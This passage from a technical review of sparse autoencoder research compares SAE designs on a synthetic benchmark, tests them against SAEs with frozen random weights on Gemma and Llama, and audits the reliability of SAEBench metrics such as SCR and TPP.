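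No design was close to perfect. Matryoshka's F1 peaked at about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels on 2 million of the same activations reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear classifier can therefore read these features from the activations, so the SAEs' errors don't come from data that makes the task impossible. The probes had a threshold tuned for each feature, and they set a realistic ceiling for any one-step encoder, about 0.09 above Matryoshka's best result.

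Raising L0 made the latents detect more occurrences of their features but also produce more false positives, and no value of L0 avoided this trade-off. SAEs on language models show the same trade-off.

The designs ranked in the same order when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried trees twice as deep, different feature frequencies and more variable strengths. Matryoshka still had the best feature scores, and Matching Pursuit still had the best reconstruction. Stronger correlations lowered F1 slightly. They also raised explained variance in every design except Matryoshka, an exception the team attributes to dead latents. These results fit the finding from the small models that an SAE can reconstruct better by mixing correlated features.

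### How Matching Pursuit reconstructs without the features

A Matching Pursuit SAE has a decoder but no separate encoder. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains, for $k$ steps in total. The example above used this same search to fit pure noise.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same features and an L0 of 25. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose even though its MCC and F1 fell. Explained variance fell for the other designs.

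The same tendency appears with noise and random directions. With 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the best one typically removes about 5% of the squared length at each step, so 25 steps explain about 70% of a vector of noise. In 1,536 dimensions, each step removes less than 1%, and 25 steps explain about 19%. A more crowded space lets a stepwise search explain more with directions unrelated to the data, which the team calls overfitting. The SAE uses accidental overlaps between directions to lower its error, but it isn't memorising its training examples, since the generator never runs out of new ones.

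This complicates the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues that a one-step encoder can't detect every sparse combination exactly. *SynthSAEBench* suggests that stronger encoders have been slow to replace the simple one because they exploit overlap instead of learning features. That may be true of Matching Pursuit, but it is only one design, and it was tested with a dictionary much smaller than the set of features. A separate search for each input recovered more than the SAE did in the tests by O'Neill and colleagues, where the dictionary had room for every feature. A search is probably most prone to misuse overlap when many of the features present have no latent of their own, because it will still use other latents to fit their part of the input.

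### Matryoshka first, Matryoshka last

For a later version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench, each with 20 and with 100 active latents.

| | Explained variance, $k=20$ | MMCS, $k=20$ | Explained variance, $k=100$ | MMCS, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
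| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

They read this as confirmation of their earlier result, because TopK recovers the most and the others combine high explained variance with low MMCS. They don't mention that ranking all eight SAEs by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by MMCS, except for one near-tie between BatchTopK and JumpReLU at $k=100$. Choosing by reconstruction alone would therefore have picked the SAE with the best directions. The absolute values are still misleading, since an explained variance of 0.80 sounds good but goes with an MMCS of 0.32. In the benchmark's own comparison, the ranking by explained variance was wrong too.

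Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rank Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but Korznikov's team ranks it below both. Several differences between the studies could contribute to this disagreement. TopK's lead doesn't contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, because plain TopK was not among the five designs they tested.

**Sparsity.** The benchmark's true L0 is 34. Korznikov used values of 20 and 100, and 100 is far outside the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested. But 20 is inside their range, and Matryoshka came last at that value too, so sparsity can't be the whole explanation.

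Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's Matryoshka SAEs had 4,096 latents, with nested inner dictionaries of 128, 512 and 2,048. For their own synthetic data, Korznikov's team used a standard split in which the smallest dictionary already has half of all latents, and they say they used the same settings for the benchmark run. A smallest dictionary that large puts little pressure on the SAE to learn general features separately from specific ones.

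The small inner dictionaries also happen to fit the benchmark, which has 128 roots, 512 children and 2,048 grandchildren. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the features are ordered by frequency with the roots first, and the 4,096 most common all belong to trees. An inner dictionary of 128 latents has exactly enough room for the roots. Nobody training an SAE on a language model could know the equivalent number. Matryoshka kept its lead when the team made the trees deeper, but that version also had 128 roots.

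Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs did badly at low L0 because many latents were dead, meaning they were almost never active. The usual remedy is an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the whole SAE missed. The smallest nested dictionary misses much more than the whole SAE does, so they computed the extra loss separately for each dictionary. This improved the SAEs, especially at low L0. They also had to adjust JumpReLU SAEs, which had around 200 dead latents with settings recommended by Anthropic and far fewer after they changed the starting threshold and the starting length of the decoder directions. If choices like these matter so much, two careful teams could easily train SAEs of the same type that differ greatly in quality.

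MMCS and MCC both average cosine similarities, but they can rank SAEs in opposite orders when there are fewer latents than features. If all 4,096 latents match features exactly, MMCS is about 0.36, because it averages over all 16,384 features, of which a quarter score 1 and the rest score about 0.15 by chance. If each latent is instead an equal mixture of four features, its cosine with each is about 0.5, and so is the MMCS. MCC, by contrast, would be 1 for the exact latents and 0.5 for the mixtures.

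TopK's scores of 0.64 and 0.83 are too high for an average over all features with only 4,096 latents. Korznikov's team must have used wider SAEs than the benchmark recommends, or averaged over the latents or a subset of the features. Either way, their numbers aren't comparable with the benchmark's MCC values. It's harder to see how the choice of measure alone could move Matryoshka from the top to the bottom.

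Random directions would score an MMCS of about 0.16 for every SAE in the table. All the SAEs score higher than that, but Matryoshka's 0.31 is only 0.15 higher. That average could mean that 18% of its directions are exact and the rest are random, or that nearly all of them are equally poor. Counting the matches above a fixed threshold, as the team did on its own data, would distinguish these cases.

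Training seems the most likely cause of the reversal, particularly the sizes of the nested dictionaries. Outside both studies, Matryoshka also leads on several SAEBench metrics for language models. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso only weakly, because those metrics are among the things that synthetic data is supposed to check. Scoring the same trained SAEs, including plain TopK, with both measures would resolve most of the disagreement, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso need less than half an hour on a single processor to train an SAE on the benchmark.

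### Does failure carry over to language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a best-case scenario because every feature in it is a single direction by construction. Even so, no SAE design recovers the features perfectly. They conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the assumption that features are single directions. Defenders of SAEs often respond to bad results on language models by saying that this assumption may be false for real features.

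The result shows that current SAEs have a fault separate from the assumption about directions, but it can't show that this assumption is harmless in language models, because SAEs could suffer from both problems at once. The benchmark is a best case only with respect to that assumption. The team acknowledges that the number of features, their overlap, the strength of the correlations and the depth of the hierarchy are all guesses. A language model could be easier for SAEs on any of them.

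Crowding is an example. Korznikov's team trained most of its SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and used L0 values from 80 to 320. If the true number of active features is in that range, interference is between about 0.19 and 0.37 of a feature's strength. The benchmark's 0.21 is near the low end of this interference range, and the 0.45 in Korznikov's synthetic data is above it. A language model can also learn directions that reduce harmful interference, as the small networks of Elhage and colleagues did, while both synthetic datasets use random or nearly random directions.

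Korznikov and colleagues argue that independent features are the easy case, so SAEs that fail on them are unlikely to do better when features have realistic dependencies. This is sound if everything else stays equal, but the SAEs failed on data with unusually strong interference, and TopK SAEs did not fail when features were equally frequent. The results are stronger evidence against particular SAE designs, as trained in these tests, than against SAEs on language models.

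Success in synthetic tests may not carry over to language models either. Korznikov's team doubts that TopK's does, because TopK SAEs with parts held at random values score about as well on a language model as fully trained ones. Those quality scores don't measure how many true features an SAE has found, so the comparison leaves open whether TopK also finds more of them in a language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have a more direct reason to expect some transfer to language models. Their benchmark reproduces four patterns seen in those models: Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs show the reverse, there is a gap between SAEs and supervised probes, and missed occurrences trade off against false alarms. But they included hierarchy and superposition because researchers already suspected that these cause problems in language models, and other kinds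 of data might produce the same patterns. They recommend using the benchmark to diagnose problems and try out new designs, then testing on language models.

The gap between TopK and BatchTopK shows why those further tests are needed. Korznikov's team chose BatchTopK and JumpReLU for its main experiment partly because of their excellent SAEBench scores. On the team's synthetic data, when all features were equally frequent, TopK found nearly all of them and the other two found almost none. With long-tailed frequencies, TopK found 43%, BatchTopK 9% and JumpReLU 7%. The SAEBench results show no comparable gap between TopK and BatchTopK. Either the gap is peculiar to the synthetic data and the way the team trained on it, or BatchTopK SAEs miss most of what TopK SAEs find in language models and the usual scores do not detect the difference.

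## SAEs with random parts held fixed, 2026

Nobody can count how many of a language model's true features an SAE has missed, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* follows its synthetic test with a negative control on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on ordinary language models while holding some of each SAE's weights at or near random values. Heap and colleagues had earlier trained ordinary SAEs on random language models. In the newer control, the activations contain whatever the language model learned, but the SAE is restricted in what it can learn about them. If a restricted SAE scores as well as an ordinary one, the score is not evidence that ordinary training found the right directions.

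The team trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens of web text for each SAE. The main results are for BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160. Each Gemma SAE had 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions.

### What each baseline can still learn

- **Frozen decoder.** Every latent keeps the random direction it started with. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active and how strongly.
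- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, so a latent is active on whichever inputs happen to project most strongly onto a random direction. The decoder still learns what to add to the reconstruction when that happens.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.

The team drew the random vectors either uniformly, with every direction equally likely, or from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. Covariance-matched vectors tend to point in the directions in which activations vary most, so a baseline that uses them contains some information about the model before training. On layer 12 of Gemma, covariance-matched initialization raised the explained variance of a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder from 0.43 to 0.57. The main results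 use this initialization for the frozen decoder and uniform initialization for the other two baselines.

Auto-interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on when latents are active and how strongly, both of which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder can therefore score well on probing through what its encoder learned. The frozen encoder is the stricter baseline for these two scores, because its latents' activity comes from random projections. Causal editing uses both the encoder and the decoder.

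### The headline figures and the tables behind them

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs on auto-interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing with one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The last two pairs come from BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, whose full results are less even:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
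|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The headline figures use the best baseline for each score. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but does badly on editing. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but is clearly behind on probing. No single restricted SAE in the table comes close to the trained one on both. Taking the best of several noisy results also favours the baselines slightly.

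*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* scored one public SAE for the same layer of Gemma five times with different random seeds. Based on the spread, two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 on one-latent probing, 0.016 on auto-interpretability and 0.004 on editing for the difference to be reliable. By these thresholds, the probing gap of 0.03 is too small to interpret from one scoring run, while the auto-interpretability gap of 0.03 is probably real. The thresholds cover only noise in the scoring, though. The editing scores in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* have standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.05 across runs, so we can't tell from scores of 0.728 and 0.720 which SAE is better.

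The tables also include significance tests, with 30 comparisons for each score, covering three layers, two SAE designs and five restricted variants (two random starts for each fully frozen baseline and one for the soft-frozen decoder). Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing, so "match" is the wrong word for most of the results. On Llama, the soft-frozen decoder did not differ significantly from the fully trained SAEs on probing or editing. This doesn't prove they are equal, because the trained SAEs' probing scores on that layer had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04, which would hide a modest difference.

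In some cases, SAEs with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder did about as well as the trained SAE. On one-latent probing at layer 12, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder and a uniform start scored 0.702, against 0.704 for the trained SAE. On editing at the same layer, the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder also did as well as the trained SAE. It reached 0.78 at an L0 of 320, while the trained SAE stayed between about 0.72 and 0.74.

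Explained variance separates the trained SAEs from the baselines most clearly. Even the frozen decoder reaches 0.57, but a score that high doesn't require learned directions. Given 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the search that fitted noise in the synthetic tests would explain about 70% of a vector of pure noise in 160 steps. An SAE's encoder chooses directions less well than that search, but real activations are also easier to fit than noise.

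### What the frozen encoder achieves

To test auto-interpretability, the team drew 200 latents at random from each SAE, excluding dead ones. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, described each latent and then judged whether each of 100 texts activated it. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5. The BatchTopK SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on average, and the trained one scored 0.90.

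With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Auto-interpretability therefore distinguishes fully trained SAEs well from this baseline, which keeps the half of the SAE relevant to the score random. Some latents in the frozen-encoder SAEs are still readable, such as one that responds to names of sports teams. The researchers chose their printed examples from the highest-scoring latents, so the examples don't show how common readable latents are.

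A random direction can pick out sports teams because the language model already groups its activations by meaning. With 160 of 73,728 latents active, an average latent responds to about 0.2% of inputs. These are the inputs whose activations project most strongly onto its direction, and similar activations have similar projections. The description "sports teams" is then accurate for the latent, but the grouping comes from the language model, and the SAE's encoder did not have to learn anything to expose it.

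Probing also favors the frozen encoder because, as Korznikov and colleagues explain, a few of its many random projections will separate almost any concept somewhat. On BatchTopK SAEs, the frozen encoder's margin over guessing was 62% of the trained SAE's on layer 12 of Gemma, 73% on layer 19 and 80% on Llama. A probing score of 0.72 is thus much less impressive than its distance from 0.50 suggests, although the trained latents do add something. The trained SAE's lead over every baseline in the table grows to between 0.05 and 0.13 when the probe can use five latents.

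The paper also compares SAEs on images, as support for its language-model results. It pairs published SAEs for four layers of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, with SAEs of the same shape whose weights are random and untrained. For latents active less than 0.1% of the time, it shows images at four levels of activation, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile, so that readers can see whether the images share a theme. Judging by eye is a weak test, as the saliency maps showed. Coherent images for a random latent could also be explained in the same way as the sports teams, since CLIP gives similar images similar activations.

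### Editing scores near one half

On two of the three layers, causal editing can hardly distinguish any of the SAEs. These are the scores for the BatchTopK designs:

| | Gemma, layer 12 | Gemma, layer 19 | Llama, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.554 | 0.493 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.641 | 0.492 | 0.492 |

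An edit with no effect scores about 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact but always leaves the others unchanged. Scores near 0.5 on layers 19 and 16 suggest that the edits there, including those made with fully trained SAEs, mostly did nothing. Perhaps by these layers the model has already copied the facts about a city from the city's name to later tokens, where the test doesn't intervene.

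An accident in the Llama experiments supports this reading. One JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder had an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.500, so its latents were useless. Its editing score was still 0.485, about 0.04 below the fully trained JumpReLU SAE's score of 0.527.

No SAE edited well on these layers, so the close scores don't show that random directions edit as well as learned ones. Some of the trained SAEs' significant wins on editing are also margins of only 0.02 to 0.04, too small to matter to anyone who wants to change a model's output. Only layer 12 provides a useful comparison, and the result there depends on the baseline. The frozen decoder achieved about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain over 0.5, the frozen encoder almost two thirds, and the soft-frozen decoder all of it.

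### Lazy training and the spherical cap

The argument therefore depends mostly on the soft-frozen decoder's results. Korznikov and colleagues explain these results by proposing that ordinary SAEs also hardly move their directions during training. They call this lazy training, a term from neural network theory for training in which weights stay close to their starting values. If so, an SAE reconstructs activations through "vanishingly small adjustments" to its random starting directions and doesn't discover new ones.

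The evidence comes from tracking a JumpReLU SAE during training. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance was 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions were still close to their initial directions. After 10%, the explained variance was 0.82, and the cosine similarities between the decoder directions and their initial directions were concentrated near 0.8.

They add a mathematical argument that a soft-frozen decoder cannot find features. Each direction can move only within a spherical cap, the set of directions whose cosine with its start is at least $\tau = 0.8$. The probability that a given feature direction lies in a given cap is at most

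$$e^{-n\tau^2/2}$$

which for $n = 2{,}304$ is less than $10^{-320}$. Multiplying by 73,728 latents still leaves less than $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE's good scores must come from combining nearly fixed random directions efficiently.

The bound is correct, but it concerns only whether a latent can point exactly at a feature. A latent can turn a long way towards a feature without reaching it. The following calculation is separate from the paper's. Let $r$ be a latent's random start and $v$ a feature direction at right angles to it, as nearly all directions are in a space this large. The direction

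$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with its start, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.02, so the latent can become about thirty times as similar to the feature as chance would make it. If the SAE uses the latent that happened to start closest to the feature, it can reach about 0.67.

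SAEs appear to use this freedom, judging by the tables. The frozen and soft-frozen decoders with a uniform start differ only in whether the directions can move within the cap. On layer 12 of Gemma, allowing that movement raised a BatchTopK SAE's explained variance from 0.430 to 0.785, closing 84% of the gap to the trained SAE's 0.852. Across all three layers and both designs, the figure is between 80% and 84%. The same movement raised the editing score on layer 12 from 0.562 to 0.728. These effects are too large for the adjustments to count as vanishingly small in practice, and the soft-frozen decoder is a poor example of an SAE that has learned nothing.

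The training histograms can be read the same way. A direction whose cosine similarity with its initial direction has fallen to 0.8 already has a component of 0.6 orthogonal to it, and this drop came after only a tenth of training. Rarely active latents also receive few updates, so they would keep the histogram close to 1 even if the frequently active latents had moved far.

SAEs trained from different random starts provide a better test, because two such SAEs would have little in common if directions stayed near their starts. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs in each of three settings on the image networks DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired each with its counterpart in the other four, using the same kind of one-to-one matching as *SynthSAEBench*. At least 10%, 39% and 68% of the pairs in the three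 settings had a cosine of 0.96 or more. By the same geometry as above, a latent that kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with an independent random start could reach only about 0.7 with a given direction in another SAE. Many of Li's latents must therefore have moved well outside the cap. The lazy-training hypothesis is thus not a general description of how SAEs learn, though it could still hold for other latents or other SAEs, since Li's models and SAE design differ from those in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For language models, Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that half of the latents on GPT-2 were stable also counts against the hypothesis.

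The results still support part of the team's argument, because an SAE can get a high editing score even when all its directions are substantially wrong. A soft-frozen latent can reach a cosine of at most about 0.67 with a typical feature, while the team's synthetic test required 0.8 to count a feature as recovered. By that standard the soft-frozen SAE recovers essentially nothing, yet on layer 12 it edits facts as well as a trained SAE. One reason may be that the test learns which latents to swap and can choose a whole group. Several latents that each point partly towards a feature can together produce a good edit, even if none of them represents the feature alone.

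### The team's replies

The November 2026 version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* considers the possibility that latents represent features collectively, as well as tighter limits of 0.90 and 0.95 for the soft-frozen decoder. Tighter limits make the baseline more convincing but still leave the decoder some freedom to learn. By the same calculation as before, a latent can still have a cosine of 0.44 with a direction perpendicular to its initial one under a limit of 0.90, and 0.31 under a limit of 0.95. Even 0.31 is about fifteen times chance. A fully frozen decoder has no such freedom, and on layer 12 its editing score was far below the trained SAE's.

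If latents represent concepts collectively, that would explain how a restricted SAE can score well, but it would not justify the usual interpretation of a high score. As in the Othello case, someone looking for one concept would not know which latents to combine.

The team has also changed what it says the baselines show. A summary posted with *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* in February 2026 described SAEs as "barely better than random baselines" and said the frozen versions matched trained ones on all standard metrics. The paper's first abstract concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML version concludes that current evaluation metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. It closes with a call for more rigorous evaluation, "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm".

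The experiments support the later conclusion much better than the earlier one. They compare scores, and a weak score can occur with good or bad latents. Korznikov and colleagues attribute bad latents to the training loss, but the small synthetic models support that explanation more directly than the frozen baselines do.

### Random dictionaries in other tests

No one seems to have independently rerun the language-model experiments or published a rebuttal yet. But other researchers have used similar controls in their own work, and some of their tests distinguish learned dictionaries from random ones much more clearly than probing does.

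Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAEs to match the same item across two differently written systems, such as a theorem stated in two proof languages. Their method compares which latents are active on each item and gives more weight to rare latents. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first. On Gemma 2 9B, the trained SAE scored 0.661 at matching theorems from Lean to Metamath, both proof languages, while a random dictionary with the same width, sparsity and weighting scored 0.146. From Lean to HOL Light, the scores were 0.898 and 0.349. The gap was much smaller where the two systems looked alike, as with Lean and Isabelle (0.961 and 0.865), and smallest on program code (0.464 and 0.417).

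This control is close to a frozen encoder, because the method never uses the decoder. The larger gap may come from how the test uses the latents. Probing needs only one projection that happens to work, while the matching task has no labels for choosing latents and needs the whole pattern of activity to identify one item among many similar ones. The weighting was also essential, since without it the trained SAE scored only 0.095 on the Metamath task, below the weighted random dictionary.

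A random dictionary can also fail by being active on too much text. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares SAE latents, individual neurons and random directions as explanations for predictions about clinical trials. One check scores each latent, neuron or direction on passages written to fit the name of a different one. Random directions and neurons had an accuracy of 36% to 66% on these mismatched passages, because they are active on almost any text, while SAE latents had 2% to 4%. This check is nearly the swapped-description test needed for the random transformers. Running it on the frozen baselines would show how specific their readable latents are.

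Li's study included SAEs with frozen random decoders. In its main test, Li matched latents from two SAEs, deleted each latent's contribution from the network separately, and compared the effects on the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first latent's effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs of trained SAE latents passed, depending on the setting. None of the 3,200 pairs that matched a trained latent with one from a frozen-decoder SAE passed in any setting. The frozen-decoder SAEs also had worse reconstructions, even though they had more active latents.

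The zero for SAEs with fixed random directions was almost inevitable. Two latents need a decoder cosine of at least 0.87 to pass at the layer where Li made the deletions, and the best match among several thousand random directions in that space is only about 0.13. The result for trained SAEs is more informative, because nothing in their construction forces two of them to agree. An SAE with fixed random directions cannot reproduce the same effect from a different start, so reproducibility is a better test of learned directions than any of the three headline scores. Passing is stronger evidence for a trained latent than failing is against it, since two SAEs might divide up the same features differently.

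Counting the latents that influence a model's output is a much weaker test. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) estimates this count from each latent's activity and the output's sensitivity to the latent's direction. An intact SAE had 328 such latents. Replacing its decoder with random directions after training left 225, so most of the count did not depend on learned directions. Replacing the encoder with a random one made nearly every latent active and raised the count about ninefold, to 3,040, so the count does not measure an SAE's quality.

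### A protocol for new SAE designs

Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone who presents standard scores as evidence of meaningful features should train all three baselines alongside the new SAE, on the same data and with the same settings. The frozen decoder should use the covariance-matched start, and the other two should use the uniform one. Researchers should then apply every score they plan to cite to all four SAEs, repeat the training with several random seeds where they can, and report the gap for each score separately rather than a single pass or fail. Each of the team's SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, so the baselines add roughly 36 hours per design and seed.

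Reporting each gap separately is good advice, and the team's own headline would have been clearer if they had followed it. The gaps are also hard to interpret without knowing the lowest score an SAE can get. On Llama, a gap of 0.04 on editing was the whole difference between a useless SAE and a trained one, while on layer 12 of Gemma the same gap would be a fifth of the trained SAE's gain. Adding an SAE that always returns the mean activation would provide that lowest score with almost no extra compute.

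Using the same settings for every SAE can also make a baseline unfairly weak. The JumpReLU SAE that explained no variance on Llama used the covariance-matched start that the protocol recommends for frozen decoders. With the uniform start, it explained 0.29 of the variance and had a probing score of 0.685. A new design could appear to beat its baseline just because the baseline failed to train, so researchers need to check that each baseline has active latents before comparing scores.

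## Auditing the scores themselves, 2026

A gap of 0.03 between a trained SAE and a frozen baseline is hard to interpret without knowing how much the score varies by chance and whether it rises as an SAE improves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin tested six SAEBench scores on both points. He scored one SAE repeatedly to measure noise, compared the scores with the SAEs' true quality on synthetic data, and tracked the scores during training.

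The six scores are auto-interpretability, causal editing (RAVEL), sparse probing, sae-probes, and the two SAEBench tests that delete latents. The sae-probes score is a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

### Two scores based on deleting latents

Suppose that someone trains a classifier to recognise doctors from short biographies, but every doctor in the training texts is a man and everyone else is a woman. The classifier can succeed by detecting gender. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures how far deleting latents repairs it. The test finds the $N$ latents whose average activity differs most between texts about men and texts about women, sets them to zero, and runs the classifier on texts where gender and profession are unrelated. The score compares the classifier's accuracy before and after the deletion with that of a classifier trained on balanced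 texts:

$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

If the biased classifier is right 65% of the time, the balanced one is right 93% of the time, and the deletion raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 72%, SCR is 0.25.

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) starts with a classifier for each of four professions. For each profession, the test deletes the $N$ latents that matter most to its classifier. The score is the resulting drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the other three. If deleting ten latents lowers the "doctor" classifier's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the others' by an average of 2, the score is 0.10. SAEBench computes both scores for values of $N$ from 2 to 500, and 10 is the standard choice.

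### Scoring one SAE five times

The noise thresholds used earlier for the frozen baselines come from Chanin's five scorings of one unchanged SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, two SAEs scored once each must differ by

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs.

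For sae-probes and causal editing, $s$ was about 0.001, or 0.2% of the score. Auto-interpretability varied by 0.5%, one-latent sparse probing by 1.2% and SCR by 4.4%. TPP averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so two SAEs would have to differ by 0.04 to be distinguishable, which is more than the average score itself.

The causal editing score is steady partly because it averages two measures, how well an edit makes the intended change and how well it leaves other facts unchanged. Each measure varied by about 0.02. Their average can vary less than that only if the two move in opposite directions, presumably because a more forceful edit improves the first and harms the second.

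The auto-interpretability threshold of 0.016 is for a sample of 1,000 latents, but Korznikov's team used 200. In another of Chanin's experiments, the standard deviation with 200 latents was about 0.010, which raises the threshold to roughly 0.04. The frozen baselines' gap of 0.03 on this score is above the first threshold but below the second, so it is less certain than the 1,000-latent threshold suggests.

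### Comparing scores with known features

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven values of L0, to test whether the scores track quality. The synthetic versions of the tasks include determining whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both active. This part of the audit excludes auto-interpretability, which needs real text, and causal editing, which needs a real language model.

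The table gives rank correlations with MCC, the average match between decoder directions and true features. A correlation of 1 would mean the score ranks the 35 SAEs correctly.

| | Fewest latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature ($k$ = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features ($k$ = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
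| SCR ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well, although its scores saturate near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP at its standard setting has no relation to MCC, and its correlation with ground-truth F1 is −0.69. It tracked MCC better on the intended negative control, features too rare for the SAEs to have latents for. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to feature mixing rather than quality.

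At $N = 10$, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs score higher on SCR than a perfect SAE built by hand from the true features. Without that comparison, SCR looks acceptable at this $N$. At $N = 50$ and above, SCR gives better SAEs lower scores.

The definition of SCR suggests a reason, though the audit doesn't test it. A perfect SAE has one latent for gender, but the test still deletes ten or 500 latents, and the extra ones can include the only latent for the profession. Deleting that latent removes all the information about the profession, whereas some would survive in a worse SAE that spreads it over many latents.

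### Scores during training

Finally, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with L0 values of 50 and 100, and scored them at 27 points during training on 1.5 billion tokens. Scores for sparse probing, sae-probes, auto-interpretability and causal editing rose as training went on. TPP scores fell in all four SAEs when $N$ was 50 or more. SCR scores fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

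Chanin assumes that training improves an SAE, and so treats a falling score as a failure of the metric. But in *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that training can move an SAE away from the true features when L0 is too low, and they estimated the right L0 for SAEs of this size on Gemma 2 2B at about 200. The SAEs in the audit are well below that, and SCR fell faster in the sparser one, so some of the decline could reflect SAEs that really got worse. The same doubt applies to TPP at $N = 500$, which rises with true quality on the synthetic data but falls during training on Gemma. Either the synthetic result doesn't hold for Gemma, or these SAEs do get worse in the respect that TPP measures.

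The objections to SCR at $N = 50$ and above and to TPP at $N = 10$ don't depend on this assumption. On the synthetic data, SCR moves in the wrong direction at those values of $N$. TPP at $N = 10$ is mostly noise.

Chanin used the same runs to measure how well each score tells SAEs apart, dividing the spread between the four SAEs by the score's jitter from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for explained variance, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for sparse probing, 2.6 for causal editing and 1.8 for auto-interpretability. However, a score that tells SAEs apart can still rank them wrongly. On SynthSAEBench, the Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but some of the worst features.

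Researchers usually compare SAEs much more alike than these. Chanin therefore trained four variants of one Matryoshka design, each from three random seeds. For one-latent sparse probing, 71% of the variation in scores came from the training seed and 5% from the variant. Only seven of 34 measures gave clear evidence of a difference between variants: four basic ones such as explained variance, two settings of sae-probes, and causal editing. Nine measures ranked a different variant first with each seed, but the audit's own calculation implies that about 13 would do so if the winners were chosen at random.

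### What the audit takes from its synthetic data

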